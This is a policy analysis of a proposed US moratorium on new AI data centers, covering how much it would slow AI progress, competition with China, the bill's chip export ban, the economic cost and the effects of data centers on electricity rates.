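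Some conservatives make nearly the opposite complaint to Koopman and Frazier's. The Washington Examiner op-ed *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* argues that the AI race will go on "whether Sanders wants it or not."

### What would stop, and what would go on

The bill would halt work on new data centers, half-built ones and upgrades on the day it became law. Growth in American computing capacity would therefore end almost at once, instead of slowing as builders finished projects already under way.

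Existing data centers would keep running, and they can support a great deal of AI development. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Nvidia's H100 chip, which analysts use as a unit of compute, can do about 10^15 operations a second but in practice reaches perhaps 40 percent of that. At that speed, 100,000 H100s would finish a run of 10^26 operations in about a month. The world had the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), so the run would need less than 1 percent of them.

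Researchers would also keep finding better algorithms, the methods by which a model learns and runs. Nothing in the bill prevents them from quickly adopting improved training methods on old chips.

The bill's effect on data centers abroad is harder to judge. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who shares many of Sanders's worries about AI, argues in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that companies would build in friendlier places. When Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022, construction continued elsewhere in the region, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed billions to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. But Singapore couldn't control whether Malaysia bought chips. The moratorium bill would bar exports of AI hardware to any country without comparable laws, and the United States already claims authority over many advanced chips that foreign factories make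 with American technology. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips account for over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's for much of the rest.

If the Commerce Department could enforce that section, American chip designers would have almost no one to sell to. American customers could not install new AI chips, except perhaps as like-for-like replacements, and most customers abroad could not receive them. The section would come much closer than the construction ban to pausing AI hardware everywhere, but Koopman and Frazier never mention it.

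### One year and two years without construction

How much would AI slow down? A rough answer needs two growth rates, one for compute and one for algorithms.

Epoch AI's figures for compute are global, but they are an adequate approximation for the United States. The country owned about 75 percent of the computing power in the group's 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers, as quoted by Human Progress. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If sales keep growing at that pace, the total stock of compute will eventually grow at the same pace. The stock has grown faster, by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, so 2.5 is the cautious choice.

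For algorithms, the usual measure is how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same level of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability using their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

C = k ln F + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since models within a generation shared a training recipe and differed mainly in scale. It came to 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

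Multiplying the two rates gives "effective compute," the amount of hardware that would be needed to match the same results with today's algorithms. Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute when the ban begins:

| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, no ban | 100 | 250 | 625 |
| Compute, ban | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Effective compute, no ban | 100 | 1,500 | 22,500 |
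| Effective compute, ban | 100 | 600 | 3,600 |

With a ban, the country would have 60 percent less hardware after one year than it would without one, and 84 percent less after two. But effective compute would still grow sixfold a year, reaching 600 units in twelve months instead of about eight. A one-year ban would therefore set AI back by about four months and a two-year ban by about eight. With the faster hardware growth rate of 3.3, the delays would be roughly five and ten months.

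Two other estimates are close to this. Ho and colleagues find that leading models gain about 0.55 points a year on their scale, and that algorithms alone would supply about 0.3 points if training compute stayed fixed. By those numbers, a ban would cut the rate of progress nearly in half, so a year-long ban would delay progress by five or six months. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay on the state of the field, attributes perhaps 60 to 80 percent of progress to algorithms, compared with the 66 percent implied by the table.

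The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' central estimates were about four, five and twenty times a year, depending on which Llama generation they used, with margins of error stretching from one to fifty. A rate of one would mean algorithms were not improving, so a ban would stop progress completely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, gives a much higher estimate of 16 to 60 times a year, based on the most efficient models to reach each level of ability. At that rate, a one-year ban would cause a delay of only two or three months.

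Newer evidence from Anthropic also supports the importance of algorithms. On 4 December its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that AI companies use this measure to set limits on themselves. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argued that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years, and that a company might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single training run.

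One of his comparisons shows how much a model can improve without a better base model. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost identical pretraining losses, yet they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. That stage also uses a lot of compute, so the example is stronger evidence against limiting pretraining than against limiting hardware. Kaplan himself calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

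### Compute for research and for daily use

The table favors skeptics of a ban by assuming that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate on a fixed stock of chips. This assumption is weak because researchers find better algorithms by testing ideas, and most of those tests require chips.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

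(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If research compute stays flat when it would have grown 2.5 times a year, and labor is the same either way, algorithms improve at 66 percent of their normal pace by the end of the first year and 44 percent by the end of the second. They become about 4.3 times better in the first year instead of six times, and about 11 times better over two years instead of 36. This raises the total delay to between five and six months after one year and about 13 months after two, so a long ban would have a disproportionately larger effect than a short one.

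Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) are more pessimistic about progress without new hardware. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* studies how long a task AI agents can complete, measured by the time a person would need for it. In its model, spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, so slower growth in compute eventually slows algorithmic progress too. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In his made-up example, a technique saves 10 percent at one scale and makes training four times as efficient at a scale 100,000 times larger. If a ban kept training runs from growing, some of those gains would never appear. Davidson thinks the effect is probably small given how companies measure their progress, though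 he was asking about a different scenario, in which AI speeds up its own development.

AI companies could offset part of the shortage by taking over chips that others now use. Epoch AI estimates that the top developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their share. If the top developers went from 40 percent to 80 percent of a fixed stock, their compute would double, which is about as much as it would normally grow in nine months. Everyone else would have a third of what they had before. The companies could do this only once, and Epoch AI says they may hold a much larger share within a few years anyway, in which case a ban that began later would constrain them more.

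If these estimates are right, Koopman and Frazier are wrong that the bill would pause AI, at least for the first year or two. But the estimates are also a problem for the sponsors, because a year without construction would give Congress only about four to six extra months before any given level of AI arrived.

Compute also runs the AI that people already use, and the labs' research plans would not cushion that use from a ban. Every chatbot answer uses chip time, so a company with a fixed number of chips has to divide them between customers and experiments. Better algorithms would let it serve more people with the same chips, but if demand grew faster, it would have to raise prices or limit use. If it put research first, its best models could keep improving while customers waited longer and paid more.

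## Newspaper editorials and op-eds: Luddism, China and investment abroad

Newspaper editors attacked Sanders's moratorium before there was a bill. Their editorials, and the op-eds that followed the March announcement, rely on three claims: that technology creates better jobs than it destroys, that China would overtake the United States if it stopped building data centers, and that companies would build their data centers abroad. Two prominent Democratic senators also make the argument about China. Most of the writers who predict that investment will move abroad don't mention section 4 of the bill, which is meant to prevent this.

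### The Examiner, the Post and Jeff Bezos

The Washington Examiner, a conservative news outlet, published its editorial after Sanders used the Sunday television shows to repeat the call for a moratorium he had first made on social media. He had complained that the richest people in the world were pushing AI to get even richer. The editors replied that entrepreneurs in a free society are supposed to do that, and that investors in railroads, factories and computers had enriched others along with themselves. They traced his worry about jobs to the Luddites and warned that China would not slow down if America did.

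The Washington Post's editorial board called the moratorium "Bernie Sanders' worst idea yet," according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. The editorial ran in early 2026, apparently before Sanders introduced the bill on 25 March. His reply mentioned a $200 billion spending plan that Amazon had announced on 5 February. The board accused politicians of "AI doomerism" and of "fearmongering" about data centers' water use, and wrote that Sanders should "be ecstatic about how much AI can help workers."

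In February 2025, the Post's owner, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, had announced that its opinion pages would defend "personal liberties and free markets" every day and leave opposing views to other publications. Free-market criticism of a construction ban is consistent with that policy. Sanders instead pointed to Bezos's business interests. "What a surprise," he said, adding that Bezos was spending $200 billion on AI and robotics and replacing hundreds of thousands of Amazon workers with robots.

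The $200 billion is Amazon's money, not Bezos's, but he is a major shareholder and has also put his own money into an AI start-up with $6.2 billion in funding. The Post disclosed the Amazon connection in the editorial. A conflict of interest is a good reason to check an argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong, and editors whom Bezos does not employ reached the same conclusion. In May, Bloomberg's editorial *Data Centers Aren’t the Enemy* (2026) called a nationwide moratorium "a historic mistake."

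Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, observed in *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Add Up* that Sanders treats billionaires as self-interested and untrustworthy, then relies on their warnings about AI to justify his bill. One answer is that people are more believable when they speak against their own interest, as an executive seems to do when he calls his own product dangerous. But an executive who warns that AI could transform the world is also telling investors that it is powerful, which weakens this answer. The answer works better for Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google before giving most of his warnings.

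Omaar mainly argues that the sponsors "started with the moratorium" and then gathered enough separate fears to support it. The bill's history partly supports her, since environmental groups proposed the moratorium first and Sanders adopted it mostly for other reasons. She wants Congress to require safety tests and transparency from AI developers, change how utilities divide their costs, and use data center investment to build up local industry. But the bill's conditions for lifting the moratorium also call for laws on AI safety, electricity bills and jobs, and the freeze is meant to make Congress pass them. Her objection is a good one against anyone who thinks that stopping construction would itself make AI safe or electricity cheap, but a weaker one against using the moratorium to get those laws passed.

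### Luddites and new jobs

The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s because they feared for their wages and trade. The Examiner says people have raised the same fear about every major invention since. It argues that although cars left little work for blacksmiths and manure collectors, technology makes workers more productive and "creates more jobs over time that are better paid."

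That is plainly true over two centuries, but the economic historian Robert Allen found that in early nineteenth-century Britain, output per worker rose for decades while ordinary wages barely moved. The Luddites had a fair point about their own prospects, even though they were wrong about their grandchildren's. Sanders mostly talks about people who are working now, so a promise about jobs "over time" does not address his concern.

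Studies from 2026 disagree about whether AI is already reducing employment among young people. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen (Banque de France, *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, October 2026). Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, November 2026).

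These results fall far short of the forecasts in the bill's findings. The Senate text quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, as saying that AI will fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months, and Ford's chief executive as predicting that half of all white-collar jobs will be lost in a decade. The results also give the Examiner's editors little reason for confidence, because a technology can hurt people entering an occupation long before its effects show up in national totals.

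A construction ban is a clumsy way to protect jobs, whatever AI does to employment. The models that might replace clerks can run in existing data centers, though scarcer and more expensive computing might slow this somewhat.

City Journal also objects to a condition for lifting the moratorium that calls for policies "to prevent job displacement." It argues that displacement means job change, not job loss, so even strong employment growth would not satisfy the bill. That definition is inaccurate, since American labor statistics count workers as displaced when they lose a job because, for instance, their employer shut down or abolished their position. But the objection still holds, because a worker who loses one job and soon finds a better one counts as displaced. Read literally, the condition would require Congress to stop AI from eliminating anyone's position, which no law could do.

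### Would China take the lead?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the bill the "Hand China the Lead on AI Act" in comments to Reason. John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, called a moratorium "China First." Daly (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data-center construction* that Fetterman agreed with a similar warning from the interior secretary and wrote that he refused "to help hand the lead in AI to China." He also thought Congress could impose "appropriate guardrails" without a halt, according to Fox News' *Sen Bernie Sanders and Rep Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez push proposal* (2026).

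Mark Warner of Virginia, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called the moratorium "idiocy" on the day of the announcement and said it "simply means China is going to move quicker," according to Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026). In July, however, he introduced bills that would set minimum federal standards for data centers, require safety tests of AI models before their release and create a fund for displaced workers, as Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner unveils AI legislative package*. These are milder versions of the three groups of conditions for lifting the moratorium. Warner and Sanders want laws on the same subjects but disagree about whether to stop construction until Congress passes them.

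The Examiner gives the fullest version of the reasoning behind these remarks. It argues that China will not pause, because its government has made AI dominance a national objective and has tied civilian AI to its military and intelligence services. It adds that international rules "tend to follow power," so a country that gives up the lead also gives up its influence over how others use AI. The Examiner takes for granted that a halt in American construction would be enough to lose the lead, and its argument depends on this assumption.

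China does seem set to keep building data centers. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, and the whole project is meant to draw about a gigawatt, TechNode (2026) reported. But the editors' claim that Chinese firms enjoy "unlimited support from the state" is wrong. Chinese labs are short of both chips and capital, according to Brookings, which puts Alibaba's AI budget at about $53 billion over three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. An op-ed on the conservative site Townhall warns that China will invest $70 billion in new data centers this year, about a ninth of what those four companies plan to spend.

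### How large is the gap?

The most detailed look at a big Chinese site comes from Epoch AI. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied satellite images of Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. AI chips give off so much heat that the number and size of the cooling units on a roof indicate how much power the building can use. The images also showed some of the fans turning. Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

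Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Horinger site in China has the computing power of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure lies between 36,000 and 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much. The paper projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. If a moratorium kept Colossus 2 from adding any chips until then, it would still have eight times Horinger's computing power.

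DeepSeek's project would not change this much. Epoch AI expects another building at Horinger to hold about 76,000 chips of the same type and add 37,000 H100-equivalents, so each chip is worth about half an H100. DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would then equal roughly 78,000 H100s, slightly less than Horinger has today. The company plans to use them to answer users' requests and currently has no plans to train models on them.

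Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Huawei also makes fewer and weaker chips than Nvidia. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply the two gaps and estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations puts Huawei even further behind, saying that a hundredfold increase in its production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's. Both estimates can hardly be right, since a hundredfold increase from one twenty-fifth would be four times Nvidia's present output, but both put China far behind.

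China had about 15 percent of the computing power in Epoch AI's 2025 dataset, a fifth of the American share. If American computing power stayed fixed and China's grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, close to the recent global pace, China would catch up in about 21 months. It would take 28 months if China's computing power doubled each year, and four years if it grew 50 percent a year.

The slower rates are more realistic under this bill, because section 4 would cut China off from American AI chips. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip that it had previously kept from China. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The bill would ban those sales, which makes Sanders tougher on China than the administration on this point.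 Anthropic argues that America's lead over China depends heavily on tightening chip controls. As an American AI company, it has an obvious interest in saying so, but critics who worry about China would probably agree.

The critics have a much better case if they measure America's lead over China in models instead of chips. Brookings puts the best Chinese models only "several months or more" behind the best American ones. At the growth rates Epoch AI has measured, a one-year construction ban would delay American AI by four to six months and a two-year ban by eight to thirteen. If Chinese developers kept up their present pace, a one-year ban could erase much of the lead and a two-year ban could erase all of it.

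A ban of a few months looks unlikely to give China the lead in AI. Chinese labs save effort by training their own models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, so slower progress in America would leave them less to copy. They would also have to overtake companies that still had several times as much computing power. But the bill sets no end date for the ban, and the danger would grow with each year that Congress failed to agree to end it.

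Losing the lead in AI might not mean losing control of the rules. The European Union has never led the internet industry, yet American companies changed how they handle personal data around the world after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, because they wanted European customers. But City Journal points out that the EU has begun to weaken its AI Act because it fears falling behind. Being ahead probably helps a country write international rules, but it also needs rules to offer, and Congress has passed no general law on AI.

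### A slowdown only if others join

Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, whom the bill's findings cite, share some of the critics' concern. Both backed a slowdown only if others joined in. Their statements therefore don't support the bill's moratorium, which would start on the day of enactment whether or not others joined.

Section 4 is the sponsors' attempt to get other countries to join the moratorium, but it doesn't require them to pause construction. To buy American hardware, a country would need laws comparable to the bill's conditions for lifting the moratorium. China could in theory pass such laws, keep building throughout and qualify for American chips before the United States had resumed construction, though in practice it would struggle to meet the conditions on union jobs and community vetoes. A clause that lifted the American moratorium if China refused to join, or that offered to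 match a Chinese halt, would have come closer to what Hassabis and Amodei described.

The Washington Times (2026) reported on 1 April that Sanders brushed aside the warnings about China. He later held a panel on AI's dangers with Chinese scientists. Others also want some kind of agreement. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank that promotes innovation, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies urged the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" AI's automation of its own research through international coordination. The institute recommends that Washington use its existing talks with Beijing to develop guidelines and prepare ways of checking compliance. It also tells Congress to make sure companies can build data centers in America, so it sees no conflict between a negotiated slowdown and more construction.

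Countries could verify a treaty to stop building data centers far more easily than one to stop research. Governments can't easily tell whether a foreign lab has stopped an experiment, but Cottier and Bye could see new buildings, backup generators and moving fans in satellite images. The sponsors have not emphasized this argument, and it supports a joint halt, which their bill does not require.

### Would the data centers go abroad?

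In an op-ed in The Washington Times (2026) on 6 April, Austin Gae argues that even a temporary federal ban would push American companies to build in the Nordic countries, which have cool weather and cheap electricity, or in India. Gae is a policy analyst at the Advancing American Freedom Foundation, part of a conservative organization that former vice president Mike Pence founded. He says the United States would lose jobs as a result, including about 1,500 construction jobs and 100 to 200 permanent ones at each site. He does not object to local moratoriums, because a company that one county turns away can build in another.

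Rich Lowry, the editor of National Review, had made the same prediction in December 2025. Companies that can't build data centers at home "will go find them overseas," he wrote in a column that the Las Vegas Review-Journal carried. The proposal had no text when Lowry wrote about it. Gae had the bill to consult but never mentions that section 4 would prohibit sending AI hardware to Sweden or India unless they passed laws like the ones Sanders wants. The Townhall op-ed goes furthest, predicting that the bill would redirect investment to China, though China is among the countries where an American company is least likely to be able to install the chips.

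Left-wing critics have made the same mistake. The newsletter scienceandpower criticized a writer in the socialist magazine Jacobin for claiming that the bill would merely push pollution overseas. The newsletter's defense of the bill on this point is sound, but its account of what would lift the ban is not.

City Journal did notice the export controls. It predicts that no country would adopt the required laws and calls the ban on exports "essentially absolute." That is a fair reading, but the magazine is wrong to say that the bill "specifically applies the export ban" to Musk, Amodei, Hassabis and the others named in the bill's findings. Section 4 covers exports to "any person" in a country without comparable laws, which is standard wording that keeps a seller from avoiding the ban by shipping to a private buyer.

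Without section 4, Gae would probably be right about where investment would go, though companies could not move quickly. AI chips worldwide draw tens of gigawatts. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have only about 2 gigawatts of AI data centers by the end of 2026 and almost 21 gigawatts by 2031. Most of that capacity is in the Nordic countries today, but France would have 37 percent by 2031. The Gulf states are also trying to attract developers with energy and capital, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank on international affairs. American projects still move faster than those in most other countries.

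Under section 4, those foreign data centers would have few chips, and buyers could not simply turn to Huawei. Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips globally because it can't meet demand in China, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

Enforcement would be harder than the two pages of section 4 suggest. Factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips, so a shipment to Norway need not pass through the United States. The Commerce Department would have to apply its existing claim over foreign-made chips almost everywhere. Smugglers have already gotten Nvidia chips into China despite years of controls aimed mainly at that one country. The section also doesn't cover renting, so a company in California could still pay for computing time in a Norwegian data center, although the supply would be nearly fixed and the price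 would rise.

The controls would become less effective the longer they lasted. Taiwan has the factories, South Korea makes the memory, and a Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the most advanced chips. These countries still depend on American designs, software and components, which would take them years to replace. But section 4 has no end date, and a permanent ban would give them a reason to start.

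### The cost to chipmakers and allies

The export controls answer Gae's objection, but at a very high economic cost. Companies and governments will spend almost $1 trillion on data centers worldwide this year, according to Carnegie, including about $670 billion from America's largest technology companies. A large part of the money goes to American chip designers, who would lose most of their customers. Investment would mostly be lost rather than moved from Virginia to Norway.

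In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a framework that capped exports of AI chips to most countries but exempted 18 close allies and partners. The Trump administration scrapped it that May. Section 4 of the bill prohibits exports rather than capping them, and it doesn't exempt allies. It also covers transfers within a foreign country, so Taiwan could be barred from equipping its AI data centers with chips made in its own factories.

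Friendly governments would probably object. The United States has needed Dutch and Japanese cooperation to keep chipmaking machines from China, and it would be asking for that help while denying both countries the finished chips. If they stopped cooperating, the section would weaken the controls that make a Chinese lead unlikely, and China might obtain the equipment it needs to catch up with Nvidia.

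At home, the sudden stop could cause a recession. Bolt (2026) reports in *Sanders Admits AI Data Center Ban Could Cause a Recession* that Sanders acknowledged the risk and blamed the technology companies for ignoring the consequences. Spending on AI data centers, hardware and networking was 1.4 percent of US gross domestic product in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The American economy normally grows by about 2 percent a year. Much of the hardware is imported, and imports do not count toward GDP, so the direct loss would be smaller than 1.4 percent. Falling share prices and unpaid construction loans could increase the total loss. A recession would also weaken the sponsors' bargaining position, because voters who had lost their jobs would press Congress to lift the ban even without the laws Sanders wants.

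## National Review and allied writers: more power supply instead of a ban

Electricity bills are the complaint about data centers that free-market writers find hardest to dismiss. Most accept that parts of the country are short of power, but they blame laws that make power plants slow and expensive to build. They would change those laws instead of banning new data centers. Whether this would protect ratepayers depends on how new data centers affect other customers' rates. Researchers have found that rates fall in some places and periods and rise in others.

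### A private grid for data centers

In *The Free-Market Case for Data Centers*, an article in the conservative magazine National Review, Follett calls most objections to data centers "nonsensical" but treats the lack of reliable power as a real problem. Demand for electricity is surging, utilities plan to retire many conventional power plants, and a new data center may wait five years for a grid connection. Follett worries mainly that data centers can't grow without power and that China is adding power plants much faster.

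His main remedy is consumer-regulated electricity (CRE), a proposal from Travis Fisher, the Cato Institute's director of energy and environment. Private companies would build power plants and wires for data centers and other large customers, with no physical connection to the public grid. The customers would sign up voluntarily, so state commissions and the federal government would not regulate the prices or investments, though environmental rules would still apply.

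In the Cato post *Derailing Data Centers Harms More than Just AI*, published on 3 April, Huddleston and Gardner (2026) recommend the same policy. They compare a data center ban to banning railroads because trains might drive up the price of coal. They argue that the law makes households share utilities that face little competition with the fastest-growing industrial customers, so homes and local businesses get rate increases while data centers resort to noisy generators. New Hampshire now lets independent companies generate and sell off-grid power without state approval, and Ohio, Utah, Oklahoma and West Virginia have taken similar steps. Reason's *The Best Way To Keep Data Centers From Driving Up Electricity Costs* (2026) also cites the DATA Act, Republican senator Tom Cotton's bill to exempt off-grid data centers from federal regulation.

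Huddleston and Gardner write that CRE has a "proven track record" of adding capacity without raising rates. That seems premature, since Ohio passed its law only in 2025 and a large power plant usually takes longer than that to build. Reason repeats a Cato claim that off-grid data centers come at "zero cost to taxpayers and ratepayers," which is also too strong. An off-grid site wouldn't need the public grid's wires, but its power plant would compete with the grid's plants for turbines and fuel. Natural gas generates 43 percent of American electricity, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026), a Columbia University review partly funded by Google's charitable arm. If private gas plants bid up the price of gas, households on the public grid will pay more.

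### Lawsuits and water

Britschgi would also make it easier to expand the public grid. His article *The Joys of Data Centers* (Britschgi, 2026), in Reason's April issue, responds to Sanders's December video. He concedes "some truth" in the claim that data centers raise bills, because prices rise when demand grows and supply doesn't. But he argues that supply can grow where governments let data center owners pay for new power plants, and that the owners' steady demand makes them ideal customers for a utility with spare power. He blames regulation and lawsuits for most of the delay in adding supply. He writes that if the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren is worried about bills, she should tell the Sierra Club and other environmental groups to stop suing over new plants.

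Steady demand is less helpful on the hottest afternoon of the year. An apartment block uses much more power that afternoon than at night, while a data center uses a lot at both times. The grid still needs enough power plants to supply the data center at the peak, unless the center's owner agrees to switch it off.

Britschgi also responds to the complaint about water. He cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's estimate that data centers consumed 46 million gallons a day in 2023, mostly for cooling. The water used to generate their electricity brings the total to about 625 million gallons, or 0.2 percent of the 322 billion gallons he gives for the whole country. That national figure includes water that power plants take from rivers and put back, so data centers' share of the water actually consumed is higher, though probably still below 1 percent. However, a national percentage is little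 help in judging whether a particular place has enough water, and data centers' use in Loudoun County has grown quickly.

### The case against green energy

Chris Talgo of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, blames high bills on the sponsors' own energy policies. In a Washington Times op-ed on 5 May 2026, he argues that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez have spent years promoting the Green New Deal, a 2019 plan to move the country off fossil fuels. Congress never enacted it, but Talgo sees parts of it in state laws and in the Inflation Reduction Act, which expanded subsidies for clean energy. He says such policies caused California's high bills and the rise in energy prices under President Biden. He proposes producing more coal, oil and gas.

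The Inflation Reduction Act is a poor example because taxpayers fund its subsidies, which tend to make electricity cheaper. In California, wildfire costs add roughly 4 cents to the price of a kilowatt-hour, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues, while the state's generous payments to owners of rooftop solar panels may add as much as 2.5 cents. Average US prices roughly kept pace with inflation between 2019 and 2024, which covers nearly all of Biden's term. Residential prices then rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025. This timing doesn't fit Talgo's account well, although policies can take years to affect bills.

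Follett and Fisher have a better target in renewable portfolio standards, state laws that require utilities to get a certain share of their power from renewable sources. The Washington Examiner's *Powering AI data centers with free market reforms* also recommends that states repeal them, and points out that nine of the ten states with the highest electricity prices have such a law. But 29 of the 50 states have one, so about six of any ten would be expected to by chance. Rivera Rivota and colleagues report that the standards that set aside a share for solar have raised prices in some states by an average of 0.25 cents per kWh. But large wind and solar farms that developers built for commercial reasons seem to have lowered prices over the past five years.

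The Washington Examiner op-ed regrets that wind, solar and batteries will make up 92 percent of the generating capacity that developers add in 2026. Discouraging these sources makes little sense if the aim is to get more power onto the grid quickly.

### How a new customer changes everyone's rates

Suppose a grid has fixed costs of $1 billion a year, mostly for wires and power plants, and sells 10 billion kWh. Its customers pay an average of 10 cents per kWh. A data center then opens and buys another 2 billion kWh a year. If serving it adds C dollars to the grid's annual costs and everyone pays the same rate, the new average is

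($1 billion + C) / 12 billion kWh

If the data center adds $100 million in costs, the average rate falls to 9.2 cents because the data center helps pay for the existing grid. If it adds $300 million, the average rises to 10.8 cents. The average stays at 10 cents if it adds $200 million, or 10 cents for each of the 2 billion new kWh. In general, rates fall when each new kWh costs less to supply than the old average.

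Supplying new data centers adds little cost where the grid has spare capacity, but a lot where a utility has to build new plants and power lines at today's prices. Utilities build for the busiest hours of the year, so much of their equipment sits idle the rest of the time. PG&E, a large California utility, uses about 45 percent of its grid's capacity. Rivera Rivota and colleagues review a study that estimates each gigawatt of new data centers could cut PG&E's average household bill by 1 to 2 percent.

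A data center on one of Fisher's private grids would leave the average at 10 cents. Other customers would avoid the increase to 10.8 cents but would also miss the fall to 9.2 cents, the benefit Britschgi expects from data centers. Free-market writers often make both arguments, but a data center that stays off the grid can't help pay for it.

Bills can also rise in another way in much of the country, where power plants sell into a wholesale market that pays every plant the price of the most expensive one needed to meet demand. If the data center raises that price by 1 cent, the other customers pay an extra $100 million for their 10 billion kWh, even though their power costs no more to produce. That would wipe out the 0.8-cent saving in the first case. The extra money goes to the owners of existing plants. It should also attract new plants, which would bring the price back down, and the free-market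 argument depends on how quickly that happens.

### When growth lowered prices

The evidence that data centers lower bills comes mostly from before 2025. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study by Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, found that states where demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024 generally had smaller price increases. In some of them, prices fell after adjusting for inflation. Britschgi quotes an energy analyst who makes the same point.

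That pattern doesn't prove that growth lowered prices, because data center developers may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap. In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) tried to address this problem with instrumental variables. This method requires a factor that affects where companies build data centers but affects electricity prices in no other way. They chose the length of the interstate highways that federal planners mapped out for each state in 1947, and used only the differences in data center growth that the highway plan could predict, after allowing for each state's population and economic output.

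They estimate that a 10 percent increase in a state's data center capacity lowered residential prices by about 0.4 percent, and that data center growth between 2019 and 2024 cut the average customer's rates by about 6 percent. Virginia's experience is at least consistent with this, since data centers use more than 20 percent of the state's electricity and its prices rose at close to the average rate.

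The highway plan predicts data centers only weakly. It scored 7.8 on the usual test of strength, and economists generally want at least 10. A second test, which is reliable even when the link is weak, clearly rejected the idea that data centers had raised prices. But neither test can rule out that highways affect electricity prices in some other way, such as by shaping where industry and suburbs grew. Watten and Blanford work for the Electric Power Research Institute, which gets much of its funding from utilities.

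DeCourcey and Saraswat similarly found, in an analysis for the utilities' trade association, that data centers had generally not raised retail rates, except in parts of the mid-Atlantic. The technology think tank ITIF uses the historical record to argue against the moratorium bill in *Four Reasons New AI Data Centers Won’t Overwhelm the Electricity Grid* (2026), calling the bill a "sledgehammer."

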